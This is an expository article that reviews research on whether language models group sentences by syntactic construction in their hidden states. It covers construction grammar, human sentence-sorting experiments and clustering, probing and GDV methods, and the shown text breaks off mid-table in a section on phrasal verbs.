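# Whether language models form clusters for syntactic constructions in their hidden states

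## What constructions are and what a model's hidden states hold

Construction grammar is a family of linguistic theories in which knowledge of a language consists of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a meaning or function. Words and idioms are constructions, and so are sentence patterns without any fixed words, such as the ditransitive pattern in "She gave him a book". Language models are neural networks that learn to predict words in text. For each word in a sentence, they compute long lists of numbers called hidden states. Since 2022, researchers have been measuring whether sentences with the same construction have hidden states that lie close together, and considering what it would mean if they do.

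In *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical Rules or Derivational Verb Templates*, Goldberg (2013) gives examples of constructions at several levels of abstraction. Words such as "jacuzzi" and idioms such as "give the Devil his due" have fixed wording, while "jog someone's memory" has an open slot. "The longer you think about it, the less you understand" belongs to a pattern that fixes little beyond the two comparatives and the word "the" before each. In the ditransitive, every slot is open. A construction can also be restricted in its use, as "once upon a time" is to one genre. In *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models*, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) adopt the same range for the study of language models. They point out that because there is no clear line between vocabulary and grammar, a larger pattern can have the same kinds of meaning as a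 word.

### One verb, several patterns

Most of the experiments on models concern argument structure, meaning how many participants a verb occurs with, what roles they play in the event, and what grammatical form they take. An argument structure construction specifies all three for a clause. Four of these constructions recur throughout the research.

| Construction | Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
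| Transitive | subject, verb, object | the subject acts on the object | Bob cut the bread |
| Ditransitive | subject, verb, two objects | the subject transfers the second object to the first | Bob cut Joe the bread |
| Caused-motion | subject, verb, object, path | the subject causes the object to move along the path | Bob cut the bread into the pan |
| Resultative | subject, verb, object, state | the subject causes the object to enter the state | Nancy sliced the tire open |

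Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, took this set from an earlier experiment in which people sorted sentences by meaning. The first three examples all use the verb "cut" but describe different events. In one, Joe is meant to receive the bread, and in another the bread ends up in a pan, though the ordinary meaning of "cut" includes neither a recipient nor a destination. Some studies add the *way* construction ("He fought his way to the top"), in which the subject makes progress along a path by means of the action. Unlike the other four, it has a fixed word, "way".

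### Where the extra meaning comes from

Lexicalists locate argument structure in the verb. Müller and Wechsler (2014), in *Lexical Approaches to Argument Structure*, illustrate this with "nibble". Its entry in the mental vocabulary lists two noun phrases, x and y, and pairs them with the meaning nibble(x, y), where x does the nibbling. The entry doesn't fix the word order, so it can serve "The rabbits were nibbling the carrots", "The carrots were being nibbled" and "a partly nibbled carrot". An entry with the fixed string "noun phrase, nibble, noun phrase" would cover only the first. Lexical rules relate entries to one another. One rule produces the passive, and another adds a recipient to a verb such as "carve", which yields "He carved her a toy". In a follow-up, *Two Sides of the Same Slim Boojum* (2014), Müller and Wechsler state the lexicalist thesis that a grammar contains words with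 their argument requirements, and rules or similar devices that relate such words.

On the constructionist account, the pattern has its own meaning, which combines with the verb's. Goldberg defines the ditransitive as a subject x, a verb, a first object y and a second object z, together with the meaning "x intends to cause y to receive z". The verb's participants merge with the construction's roles where they are compatible. In an experiment Goldberg cites, 60% of people said that the invented verb "moop" meant "give" in "She mooped him something", and the others chose meanings that kept some literal or metaphorical transfer. Because the verb was invented, they could not have learned this from it. The effect is subtler with familiar verbs. "Sam baked Pat a cake" requires that Sam intends Pat to have the cake, whereas "Sam baked a cake for Pat" can also mean that Sam is doing Pat's baking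 for a third person.

The stock example in this dispute is "He sneezed the napkin off the table". "Sneeze" ordinarily involves only the person sneezing. Constructionists say the verb keeps that meaning here, and the caused-motion construction supplies the napkin and the path. Goldberg objects that a lexical rule would have to create a second verb "sneeze", meaning roughly "to cause to move by sneezing", and that no language is likely to have a separate word for that. The rule would also have to create extra verbs for "cough", which Goldberg finds in at least seven patterns, including "She coughed herself hoarse" and "She coughed her way to the emergency room".

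Müller and Wechsler reply that this misdescribes what lexical rules produce. For "Mary kicked Joe the ball", the rule yields cause(kick(x, y), receive(z, y)), which keeps the ordinary two-participant "kick", rather than an unanalysed relation, cause-to-receive-by-kicking(x, y, z). Constructionists assume the same composite. A rule for "sneeze" would work the same way. The difference, on their account, is that the lexical rule's output is still a word and can undergo whatever other words can. It can be made passive ("The napkin was sneezed off the table") or joined with another verb, as in "She then offered and made me a wonderful espresso", where "offered" and "made" share the recipient "me". If "made" acquires a recipient only by entering a sentence pattern, it is hard to see how it could join with "offered" beforehand.

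The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Goldberg distinguishes older lexical rules from newer templates that enclose a verb without replacing it, and calls the templates "close cousins" of constructions. The main remaining objection is that, for sentences like "She laughed her way across town", a template would have to create a verb that requires a possessive and the noun "way", and verbs do not generally have such requirements. Müller and Wechsler accept that some phrasal patterns, such as "student after student", have meanings, and find it plausible that the ditransitive contributes one. They add that nobody has found a meaning for the plain transitive that affects whether a sentence is true. This is a difficulty for experiments that treat all four patterns in the table as equally good examples of a form paired with a meaning.

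Experiments with human readers also don't settle whether people understand sentences like "Frank sneezed his napkin off the table" through a construction or a lexical rule. In *How to Sneeze a Napkin off the Table*, Ungerer, Antal and de Almeida (2026) timed people as they read such sentences word by word, first with 80 participants and then with 120 in a replication. Compared with "pushed", "sneezed" caused immediate difficulty after the verb, which eased quickly at "off the table". In an eye-tracking experiment with 55 people, readers resolved the difficulty more successfully than they did in nonsensical sentences such as "Frank arrived his napkin off the table". Readers evidently combine the verb with the rest of the clause quickly, but both a construction and a lexical rule applied on the fly would predict this.

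On either theory, ditransitive sentences share something beyond their individual verbs, whether a construction or the output of one lexical rule. If a language model groups these sentences together, that counts against the crude view that the bare verb determines a clause's meaning, but not against Müller and Wechsler's view.

### From a sentence to a set of vectors

Most of these studies examine BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. *Analysis of argument structure constructions in the large language model BERT* (Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss, 2025) describes how it works. A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a special token called [CLS] at the start and a different one at the end. Each token receives an input vector, a list of numbers that represents which token it is, which segment of the input it belongs to, and its position.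 The input vectors pass through twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and a small neural network transforms the result. By the upper layers, the vector for "cut" reflects the sentence around it as well as the word itself.

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. In the standard version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. The model has 12 layers, and researchers often count the input vectors as layer 0, which makes 13. "Bob cut the bread" has six tokens, including two special tokens that BERT adds, so BERT computes 6 × 13 = 78 vectors for it, or 59,904 numbers.

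How a model learns determines what its hidden states can contain. BERT and its successor RoBERTa are masked models, which are trained to predict missing words in a text from the words on both sides. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a cloze test, the fill-in-the-gap exercise used in language classes. Pythia, a family of openly available research models, and the models behind today's chat assistants predict each token from the ones before it, so a token's hidden state can't reflect anything that comes later in the text.

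In a left-to-right model such as Pythia, the hidden state for "cut" is the same at every layer in "Bob cut the bread", "Bob cut Joe the bread" and "Bob cut the bread into the pan", because the words up to that point are the same. The transitive and caused-motion sentences have the same vectors through "bread" and first differ at "into". In BERT, the vector for "cut" can differ among all three sentences from the first layer on. Looking for the construction at the verb will therefore reveal less of it in Pythia than in BERT, regardless of what the two models have learned.

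### One vector for a whole sentence

To compare sentences of different lengths, researchers usually reduce each to a single sentence vector. There are three common ways to do it.

The simplest way to get one vector for a sentence is to average its token vectors at one layer. Li and colleagues do this for RoBERTa at the second-to-last layer, because they consider the last layer too specialised for the training task. *Meaning-infused grammar* (Rakshit and Goldberg, 2025) averages at each of the 24 layers of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. With BERT, one can instead take the vector of [CLS], a token at the start of the input that gathers information from the whole sentence. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) uses this vector to measure clustering. In a left-to-right model, the first token can't receive information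 from later ones, so the natural single choice is the last token, the only one whose vector can draw on the complete sentence. However, the model uses that vector to predict what comes next, and the vector also reflects which word or punctuation mark ends the sentence.

The choice matters most at the input. [CLS] always comes first, so its input vector combines the same token, segment and position embeddings in every sentence. Because this layer 0 vector never varies, no method can use it to separate constructions, and a classifier choosing among four equally common constructions would be right a quarter of the time. A curve based on [CLS] therefore starts at chance. A rise after layer 0 shows that information has reached [CLS] from the other tokens, but that information may not be about constructions.

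An average of input vectors behaves differently because it includes every word of the sentence. It barely reflects word order, so "Bob cut Joe the bread" and "Joe cut Bob the bread" have nearly the same average. But caused-motion sentences contain words such as "into" and "onto", and every instance of the *way* construction contains "way", so averages can separate these sentences before the model has done any processing. Two studies of the same model could therefore both be correct even if one reports no separation at layer 0 and the other reports plenty.

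### Distance between vectors

A cluster is a set of points that lie closer to one another than to the points of other sets, so it depends on how one measures closeness. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, notes that the individual dimensions of word vectors have no meaning, and that meaning comes from which vectors are near each other. One common measure is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their coordinates. Another is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

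Euclidean distance and cosine distance can disagree about which vector is nearest. For the sentence vectors A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, 3), the Euclidean distance from A is 5 to B and about 1.41 to C, so C is nearer to A. But B, though twice as long as A, points in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0. The cosine similarity of A and C is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which gives a cosine distance of 0.04, so B is nearer to A by this measure.

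Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the conflict. A and B then both become (0.6, 0.8), and C becomes (0.8, 0.6). For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two measures always rank neighbours in the same order. The same formulas apply to vectors with 768 coordinates. Rakshit and Goldberg scale their vectors this way, while Li and colleagues report plain Euclidean distances.

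### Three questions about a cluster

Asking whether models form clusters for constructions involves three questions. The first is whether sentences that share a construction tend to lie nearer to each other than to sentences with a different one, as when two ditransitives are closer to each other than to caused-motion sentences. This can be measured, and the result holds for a particular model, layer, sentence vector and distance measure.

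Even if a model's hidden states separate these sentences, the construction may not be the reason. In the table above, the caused-motion sentence has seven words and a preposition, the transitive has four words and no preposition, and the ditransitive has a second person's name. A model whose hidden states reflected only length, prepositions and names would separate the sentences without having learned any pairing of form with meaning. Properties that vary with the construction and could produce the same result are called confounds. According to Weissweiler and colleagues, even where the vectors do reflect the construction, comparing them does not show whether the model has identified where the construction begins and ends, or which words can fill its slots.

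Finally, hidden states may differ by construction without the difference affecting the model's predictions. Testing whether it does requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes the input or a hidden state and observes whether the output changes.

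## Whether sentences group by construction or by verb

"Chris threw Linda the pencil" shares the ditransitive construction with "Beth got Liz an invitation" and a verb with "Pat threw the keys onto the roof". If the verb determines most of a clause's meaning, the two sentences with "threw" should seem more alike than the two ditransitives. Linguists tested this by having people sort sentences on cards, and Li and colleagues later adapted the test for language models.

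### Sorting cards by meaning

In 1970, Healy and Miller crossed five transitive verbs with five subjects and asked people to sort the resulting 25 sentences by meaning. Perek (2012), in *Alternation-based generalizations are stored in the mental grammar*, recounts that people grouped sentences that shared a verb more often than sentences that shared a subject. Healy and Miller concluded that the verb was the main determinant of sentence meaning. But all 25 sentences had the same construction, so the experiment could not show what the construction contributes.

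Bencini and Goldberg (1999), in *Constructions as the Main Determinants of Sentence Meaning*, used the same sorting method but varied the construction instead of the grammatical subject. They crossed four verbs (throw, get, slice, take) with four constructions (transitive, ditransitive, caused-motion, resultative) and gave 17 people the 16 sentences on separate cards. Participants had to sort the cards into four piles of four by overall meaning. Seven (41%) sorted entirely by construction, none sorted entirely by verb, and ten produced mixed piles. Their full report, *The Contribution of Argument Structure Constructions to Sentence Meaning* (2000), adds that people tend to sort things along a single dimension, which should have favoured the verb.

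Two scores measure how mixed a sort is. The construction deviation is the number of cards that would have to change piles to group the sentences purely by construction, and the verb deviation is the number that would have to change piles to group them purely by verb. Someone who sorts purely by construction has a construction deviation of 0 and a verb deviation of 12, because each of the four piles has one card for each verb, and three of its four cards would have to move.

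The averages were 3.2 for construction and 9.8 for verb. The instructions had used examples such as "kick the bucket" and "kick the dog" to show that similar wording can have different meanings. Bencini and Goldberg suspected that these examples had influenced people, so they ran the experiment again without them. Valenzuela Manzanares and Rojo López report in *What can language learners tell us about constructions?* that the averages were then 5.7 and 5.5, with no significant difference. So native speakers can sort by construction, but they showed a clear preference for it only after a hint that the same word can mean different things.

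### Learners of English and speakers of other languages

Several researchers repeated the experiment with learners of English. Liang (2002) tested Chinese speakers at three levels. Gries and Wulff (2005), in *Do foreign language learners also have constructions?*, tested German students, replacing "slice" with the more familiar "cut" and giving no examples. Valenzuela Manzanares and Rojo López did the same with 50 Spanish students. Martínez Vázquez (2004), in *Learning Argument Structure Generalizations in a Foreign Language*, tested two smaller Spanish groups.

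| Participants sorting English sentences | Construction deviation | Verb deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, with examples (17) | 3.2 | 9.8 |
| Native speakers, without examples | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Chinese speakers, beginners (46) | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Chinese speakers, intermediate (31) | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Chinese speakers, advanced (33) | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| German speakers, advanced (20) | 3.45 | 8.85 |
| Spanish speakers (50) | 3.52 | 8.94 |
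| Spanish speakers (16) | 6.75 | 6.0 |
| Spanish speakers (11) | 5.8 | 6.9 |

Liang's beginners leaned slightly towards the verb, and the more advanced groups leaned increasingly towards the construction. At least half of the German students sorted almost purely by construction, since the median deviations were 1 for construction and 11 for verb. A minority who sorted differently raised the average deviation for construction to 3.45. The result for the 50 Spanish students is hard to attribute to their first language, because Spanish has no close equivalent of the English resultative or caused-motion construction and forms its ditransitive differently.

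Gries and Wulff also counted how often participants put each pair of sentences in the same pile, and ran a cluster analysis on the counts. It produced four groups that matched the four constructions exactly. The resultative and caused-motion groups were the most alike, the transitive came next, and the ditransitive was the least similar to the rest. Participants put sentences with "cut" together over 40% more often than sentences with the other verbs, but the difference between verbs was not statistically significant.

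People who sort sentences by verb don't always think the verb determines the meaning. Martínez Vázquez asked the students to translate the sentences before sorting them. One student translated "got" as three different Spanish verbs, meaning roughly "obtained", "netted" and "inflated", and then sorted entirely by the English verb. She evidently knew that the sentences with "got" described different events.

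Experiments in other languages gave mixed results. Martínez Vázquez had 16 native speakers sort Spanish sentences. Of their 64 piles, 30 followed the construction, 32 the verb, and 2 neither. Li and colleagues report that in a German experiment by Kirsch (2019), 40 participants sorted mainly by verb. The participants had completed a different experiment beforehand, which Kirsch thought might have influenced them. Baicchi and Della Putta (2019) tested 25 learners of Italian, who preferred to sort by construction.

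### Giving the task to a language model

Li and colleagues wanted far more than 16 sentences, so they used templates to generate 1,000 sets of 16. For each set, they drew four verbs at random from ten that fit all four constructions: cut, hit, get, kick, pull, punch, push, slice, tear and throw. They filled in names, objects and endings to suit each verb, producing sentences such as "Harry sliced the bread" and "James kicked the door open".

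To imitate different levels of proficiency, they used RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion tokens of text, and the MiniBERTas, versions of it trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. A clustering algorithm grouped the 16 sentence vectors in each set, averaged at the second-to-last layer, in place of a person sorting 16 cards.

The algorithm was agglomerative clustering. It begins with every sentence in a group of its own, merges the two closest groups, and repeats. After 12 merges, four groups remain. Once groups have several members, the algorithm needs a rule for which two are closest. A common choice is Ward's method, the default in scikit-learn, the software library that Li and colleagues used. It chooses the merger that least increases the total squared distance between the sentences and the centres of their groups. If groups A and B have n and m members, and their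 centres are a distance d apart, merging them adds

nm / (n + m) × d².

Merging two single sentences that are 2 units apart adds 1/2 × 4 = 2. Merging two groups of four whose centres are also 2 units apart adds 16/8 × 4 = 8, so the method tends to join small groups before large ones. It never undoes a merger, and the final groups can differ in size.

### Counting the misplaced sentences

The four groups come without labels, so scoring them requires matching each group to one of the four constructions, which can be done in 24 ways. The construction deviation is the number of misplaced sentences under the best matching. The verb deviation is the same count when the groups are matched to the four verbs instead. Li and colleagues found the best matchings with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that avoids checking every possibility.

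Suppose that the verbs are a, b, c and d, and that the clustering produces these groups:

- Group 1 has all four transitive sentences.
- Group 2 has the ditransitives with a, b and c, and the resultative with a.
- Group 3 has the ditransitive with d and all four caused-motion sentences.
- Group 4 has the resultatives with b, c and d.

Counting the members of each group by construction and by verb gives the following table.

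| Group | Transitive | Ditransitive | Caused-motion | Resultative | Verb a | Verb b | Verb c | Verb d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best match by construction pairs groups 1–4 with the transitive, ditransitive, caused-motion and resultative, in that order. This puts 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 14 sentences in the right group, so the construction deviation is 2. The two misplaced sentences are a resultative that belongs in group 4 and a ditransitive that belongs in group 2. The best match by verb pairs group 2 with a, group 3 with d, and groups 1 and 4 with b and c. This puts only 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 sentences in the right group, so the verb deviation is 10.

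The two scores depend on each other. Each combination of construction and verb occurs only once in the set, so at most one sentence per group, or four in total, can be in place by both construction and verb. If C sentences are in place by construction and V by verb, C + V can't exceed 16 + 4 = 20, and the deviations, 16 − C and 16 − V, must add up to at least 12. For example, a construction deviation of 2 implies a verb deviation of at least 10. In the table of human results, the native speakers without examples (11.2) and the intermediate Chinese speakers (11.5) fall below this minimum. Strict counting can't produce those averages, so either the researchers counted differently or a figure is wrong. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little.

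The verb deviation is 12 only when every group has exactly one sentence for each verb. Random groups usually repeat a few verbs and constructions, which lowers both deviations below 12. A construction deviation somewhat below 12 is therefore not evidence of sorting by construction.

### More training text, more sorting by construction

Sentences grouped more by verb than by construction only in the model trained on 1 million tokens. In the models trained on 10 million tokens or more, they grouped more by construction, and this tendency grew with the amount of training text. All the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Because a few dimensions with very large values can dominate Euclidean distance, Li and colleagues also rescaled every dimension, and the results hardly changed.

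They compare the trend with Liang's learners, who also moved from the verb towards the construction as they learned more English. The comparison is looser than it looks because the figures for native speakers, deviations of 4.45 and 7.65, are averages of Bencini and Goldberg's two runs. One run found a strong preference for the construction and the other found none.

The 1,000 sets in the significance tests are also less varied than their number might suggest. Ten verbs yield only 210 combinations of four, so each combination appears about five times on average, and every set uses the same four templates. The tests show that the result doesn't depend on which names and objects filled the slots, but not that it would hold for other verbs or constructions, or for sentences that people wrote.

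For German, Italian and Spanish, Li and colleagues used the sentences from the human experiments. In each language, they tested multilingual BERT, which was trained on many languages, and a model trained only on that language. Every model grouped the sentences more by construction than by verb, including in German, where people had sorted more by verb. But each model was tested on only one set of 16 sentences per language, which gives a single pair of scores and no measure of how much they would vary with other sentences. Li and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about statistical significance or differences between languages.

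The Spanish set also replaces the caused-motion and resultative constructions with one for accidental events ("A Juan se le rompieron los pantalones", roughly "Juan's trousers tore on him") and one for general properties ("La porcelana se rompe con facilidad", "China breaks easily"). All four sentences about accidents contain "se le", and all four ditransitives contain "le" and "a", so a model could group these sentences by those words alone.

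### Four groups, whether or not there are four clusters

Agglomerative clustering produces four groups because the researcher sets that number. It would also divide sixteen points spaced evenly along a line into four groups, though no clear gap separates those groups. The deviation scores show which labels the groups match more closely. They don't show whether there are gaps between the groups, or whether three or seven groups would describe the vectors better.

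Li and colleagues plotted the sentence vectors using principal components analysis, which projects them onto the two directions in which they vary most. For RoBERTa, the sentences formed visible clusters by construction. For the model trained on 100 million tokens, the pattern was unclear, even though its scores had favored the construction sort. Two dimensions leave out much of the variation, so the plot may miss some clusters. Still, the scores alone are not evidence that the model has four distinct clusters. One could look for them by computing a separation score for every number of groups from 2 to 15 and checking whether it peaks at four.

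### What sentences from one template share

In *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models*, Weissweiler and colleagues argue that the models must have recognised a pattern shared by sentences with the same construction, because the test sentences had no words in common. Li and colleagues also say that sentences within a construction did not overlap in vocabulary. This is roughly true of names and nouns but not of other words. In their printed example set, two of the four resultatives end in "apart" ("John sliced the book apart", "Bob cut the bread apart"). Two of the caused-motion sentences contain "onto" and the other two contain "into".

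Even without any shared words, length and word classes would still be confounds, because all the sentences in a construction in the same example set have the same number of words and the same mix of word classes.

| Construction | Words | Names | Verbs | "The" | Nouns | Prepositions | Result words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ditransitive | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
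| Caused-motion | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Resultative | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A program that only counted word classes, ignoring word order, would give the four sentences in each row the same vector and each row a different vector. Clustering those vectors would sort the sentences perfectly by construction, with deviations of 0 and 12. RoBERTa's result therefore doesn't require knowledge of what the constructions mean. Word classes could also explain the trend with training data, since models may get better at representing them as they see more text.

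The result counts against the idea that the vectors mostly reflect content words. Nouns such as "ball" and "box" recur across constructions in the example set, and the verbs do so by design, so shared content words should have made the sentences less likely to group by construction. Some grammatical information outweighed them, at least in models trained on 10 million tokens or more. In the same paper, Li and colleagues used nonsensical "Jabberwocky" sentences to try to isolate the meaning of constructions.

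People could also have sorted the cards by form, but the instructions asked them to use meaning. Perek gave native speakers sentences that they could group either by a single construction or by a meaning that two constructions share, as "Mary gave John a book" and "Mary gave a book to John" do. The speakers chose the shared meaning more often, which suggests that people can follow such an instruction even when forms differ. A clustering algorithm receives no such instruction and groups vectors by whatever contributes most to the distances between them. The same four groups that suggest a person understands meaning may therefore reflect sentence length or word classes in a model.

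The choice of verbs also puts the verb at a disadvantage. Bencini and Goldberg chose verbs with clearly different meanings, whereas Li and colleagues' list has near-synonyms. About a quarter of the possible verb combinations (55 of 210) include both "cut" and "slice" or both "hit" and "punch", and the set they print has "slice" and "cut". A model that sorted strictly by verb meaning might put all eight "cut" and "slice" sentences in one group, which would still give it a verb deviation of at least 5.

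The verb's other disadvantage is that averaging gives it the same weight as "the". It supplies one of four word vectors in a transitive sentence and one of seven in a caused-motion sentence, while a person reading the card can give it much more weight. Comparing the vectors at the verb's position would be a useful check, since in RoBERTa those can also reflect the rest of the sentence.

### Newer models

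No one appears to have published a repeat of the test of whether sentences group by verb or by construction on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Liu and Wu (2026) still used BERT, and they collected their sentences from fiction rather than pairing every verb with every construction. It is therefore unknown whether today's much larger models would group sentences by construction more strongly.

The closest recent work, *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (Dunn and Eida, 2025), tests the effect of forcing a split where no difference should exist. Dunn and Eida collected 100 sentences for each of five clause types, including passives and double objects. They averaged the token vectors from the last two layers of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, then tried to divide each clause type in two with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres.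 K-means left the passive as a single group but split the other four. Classifiers trained to tell the two groups within a clause type apart scored between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers for the five real clause types scored lower, between 0.88 and 0.93.

The researchers could find no grammatical difference between the halves. "You can change the color of a control" fell on one side and "You change the layout by moving the fields to predefined drop areas" on the other. Dunn and Eida conclude that the model had "hallucinated" constructions, but the scores don't establish that. K-means with two centres always divides the points along a flat boundary halfway between the centres, and their classifier, logistic regression, learns the same kind of boundary. The classifier should succeed whenever the vectors vary strongly in some direction, whether because of topic, style or anything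 else. The experiment does show that researchers can divide sentence vectors neatly, and get a high score for the division, even when it doesn't correspond to any construction.

They also gave GPT-4 a task closer to the card sort. Each prompt named an invented construction, such as the "Reverted Focus construction", gave one example, and asked which three of six sentences were instances of it. All six had the same real construction, yet GPT-4 almost always picked some. Its choices were between 90% and 95% consistent across prompts. But each invented name had 100 prompts, each using six sentences drawn from a set of 100, so any given pair of sentences appears together only 0.3 times on average. Most pairs that appear together do so only once, so GPT-4 has no chance to treat them inconsistently. If the score includes these pairs, it will be high even for arbitrary choices.

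## The difference between a cluster and information a classifier can read out

Researchers who report that a model separates constructions may be making any of four claims about its hidden states:

- A linear probe can predict the construction from them.
- Sentences with different constructions are far apart compared with sentences that share one.
- A clustering algorithm recovers the constructions without using the labels.
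- The constructions look separate in a two-dimensional plot.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Studies of constructions often combine several measures and treat them as confirming one another, so it matters what each can detect.

### What a linear probe measures

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a sentence's syntactic construction, from a model's hidden states. Training the probe does not change the model.

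A linear probe computes a score for each construction by multiplying every coordinate of the hidden state by a learned weight and adding the results. It then picks the construction with the highest score. With two constructions, this divides the space along a flat boundary. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines (SVMs) do this and differ only in how they choose the weights.

Researchers have to score a probe on sentences it was not trained on, because high-dimensional vectors are easy to separate. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate up to 769 points under any labelling, unless the points happen to line up in unusual ways. Liu and Wu had 800 sentences and used five-fold cross-validation, training on 640 and testing on the other 160 in each of five rounds. Their probes could have fitted 640 random labels perfectly. The probes' accuracy of over 90% is informative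 only because it was measured on the sentences left out of training.

Even on new sentences, a probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Belinkov describes studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from models with random weights. A flexible probe may also learn the task itself rather than read out an answer that the model has already computed, so many researchers prefer linear probes and check them with control tasks, in which the labels are random. Others argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states contain. With either kind of probe, high accuracy shows that the information is available but doesn't show that the model uses it.

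A probe can give a large weight to one useful coordinate and almost none to the other 767. But every coordinate contributes to ordinary distance, even those unrelated to the construction.

### How to calculate the generalized discrimination value

The usual score for distances in this research is the generalized discrimination value (GDV). Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, proposed it for comparing the layers of a neural network. For a set of labelled vectors with D dimensions, the calculation has four steps:

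1. In each dimension, subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation and halve the result: s = ½ × (x − μ) / σ.
2. For each class, average the Euclidean distances between all pairs of its vectors. Average these figures over the classes to get W, the distance within classes.
3. For each pair of classes, average the distances from the vectors of one to the vectors of the other. Average these figures over the pairs of classes to get B, the distance between classes.
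4. Subtract and rescale: GDV = (W − B) / √D.

The GDV is close to 0 if the labels are unrelated to the vectors, and becomes more negative as the classes separate. In examples from Schilling and colleagues, two round clouds of points in a plane have a GDV of −0.72 when their centres are five standard deviations apart in each dimension, and −0.14 when they are only one standard deviation apart in each.

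Schilling and colleagues describe a score of −1 as perfect separation, and Ramezani and colleagues repeat this description for four constructions. The description is correct for two classes of equal size, but with four classes the score can't reach −1.

The limit follows from the first step, which gives every dimension a variance of ¼. The average squared difference between two randomly chosen values is twice the variance, or ½, so the average squared distance between two randomly chosen vectors is D/2. Separation is greatest when each class shrinks to a single point, because pairs within a class are then at distance 0. With L classes of equal size, a fraction (L − 1)/L of all pairs come from different classes, and these pairs have to supply the whole average. Their mean squared distance is therefore

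(D/2) × L / (L − 1).

An average distance can't exceed the square root of the average squared distance. Dividing that square root by √D gives

lowest possible GDV = −√( L / (2(L − 1)) ).

The lowest possible GDV for two classes is −1. For four classes it is −√(2/3), or about −0.82, and the score reaches it only if each class collapses to a single point and the four points are equally far apart. A reader who takes −1 as the end of the scale will therefore underestimate how well four constructions are separated. Unequal class sizes also shift the limit. If one class has 10% of the vectors and the other has 90%, the score is −1.67 when each class collapses to a single point. Strictly, then, the GDV is not comparable across different numbers or sizes of classes, although Schilling and colleagues present it as comparable.

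### Near-perfect accuracy with a score near zero

Suppose two equally large classes of vectors have 768 dimensions. In the first dimension, their centres are six within-class standard deviations apart. In the other 767, which vary independently, the classes are identically distributed.

A linear probe with enough training examples will put its boundary halfway between the centres, three standard deviations from each. If the values are normally distributed, 99.9% of them fall on the correct side.

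To calculate the GDV, we can set the spread within each class to 1. The centres lie 3 units on either side of the overall mean, which adds 9 to the variance of the first dimension, for a total of 10. After step 1, the squared distance between the centres is 36 / (4 × 10) = 0.9. Each of the other 767 dimensions adds an average of ½ to the squared distance between any two vectors, whatever their classes, for a total of 383.5. The spread within each class in the first dimension adds another 0.05.

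| | Within a class | Between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance | 383.55 | 384.45 |
| Typical distance | 19.584 | 19.607 |

The difference is about −0.023. Dividing it by √768, or about 27.7, gives a GDV of about −0.0008. A classifier can tell the classes apart almost perfectly, even though two vectors from the same class are hardly any closer together than two from different classes.

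The GDV would be −0.77 with the first dimension alone. Schilling and colleagues state that the GDV does not depend on the number of dimensions, but they showed this by copying an existing dimension, which repeats the difference between the classes. Copying the first dimension 767 times would leave the GDV at −0.77, whereas adding 767 dimensions of unrelated variation brings it almost to zero.

Classes can also get a strong GDV when no linear classifier can fully separate them. Suppose four tight groups sit at the corners of a square, with one class at two opposite corners and the other class at the remaining two. A straight line can put at most three corners on the correct side, so no linear classifier exceeds 75%. After rescaling, the sides have length 1. Half the pairs within a class share a corner and the other half are a diagonal apart, so the mean within-class distance W is about 0.71.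 All pairs from different classes are one side apart, so the mean between-class distance B is 1. The GDV is (0.71 − 1) / √2, or −0.21, which is far stronger than in the first example.

The GDV is therefore not a measure of linear separability. Liu and Wu treat it as one when they call layer 4 of BERT, where their GDV is most negative, the point of "optimal linear separability". Their linear probes had already passed 90% at layer 2.

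Schilling and colleagues found that the GDV tracked accuracy in the final layer of image classifiers. Training had pushed those networks to keep the differences between the classes and discard everything else. Training doesn't push a language model to discard the topic, tense or vocabulary of a sentence, and differences in these add to the distance between two sentences with the same construction.

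### Phrasal and prepositional verbs in BERT

In *Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models*, Kissane, Schilling and Krauss (2025) applied linear probes and the GDV to the same hidden states and got very different results. They compared phrasal verbs, as in "look up the word", with prepositional verbs, as in "look after the child". Both have the same sequence of elements, but the particle of a phrasal verb can also follow the object ("Turn the light off"), while a preposition can't ("Look the painting at").

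One study took 5,135 examples from the British National Corpus and computed two kinds of vector for each at every layer of BERT: the hidden state of the verb ("give" in "give up") and the average hidden state over the whole sentence.

| | Verb | Sentence average |
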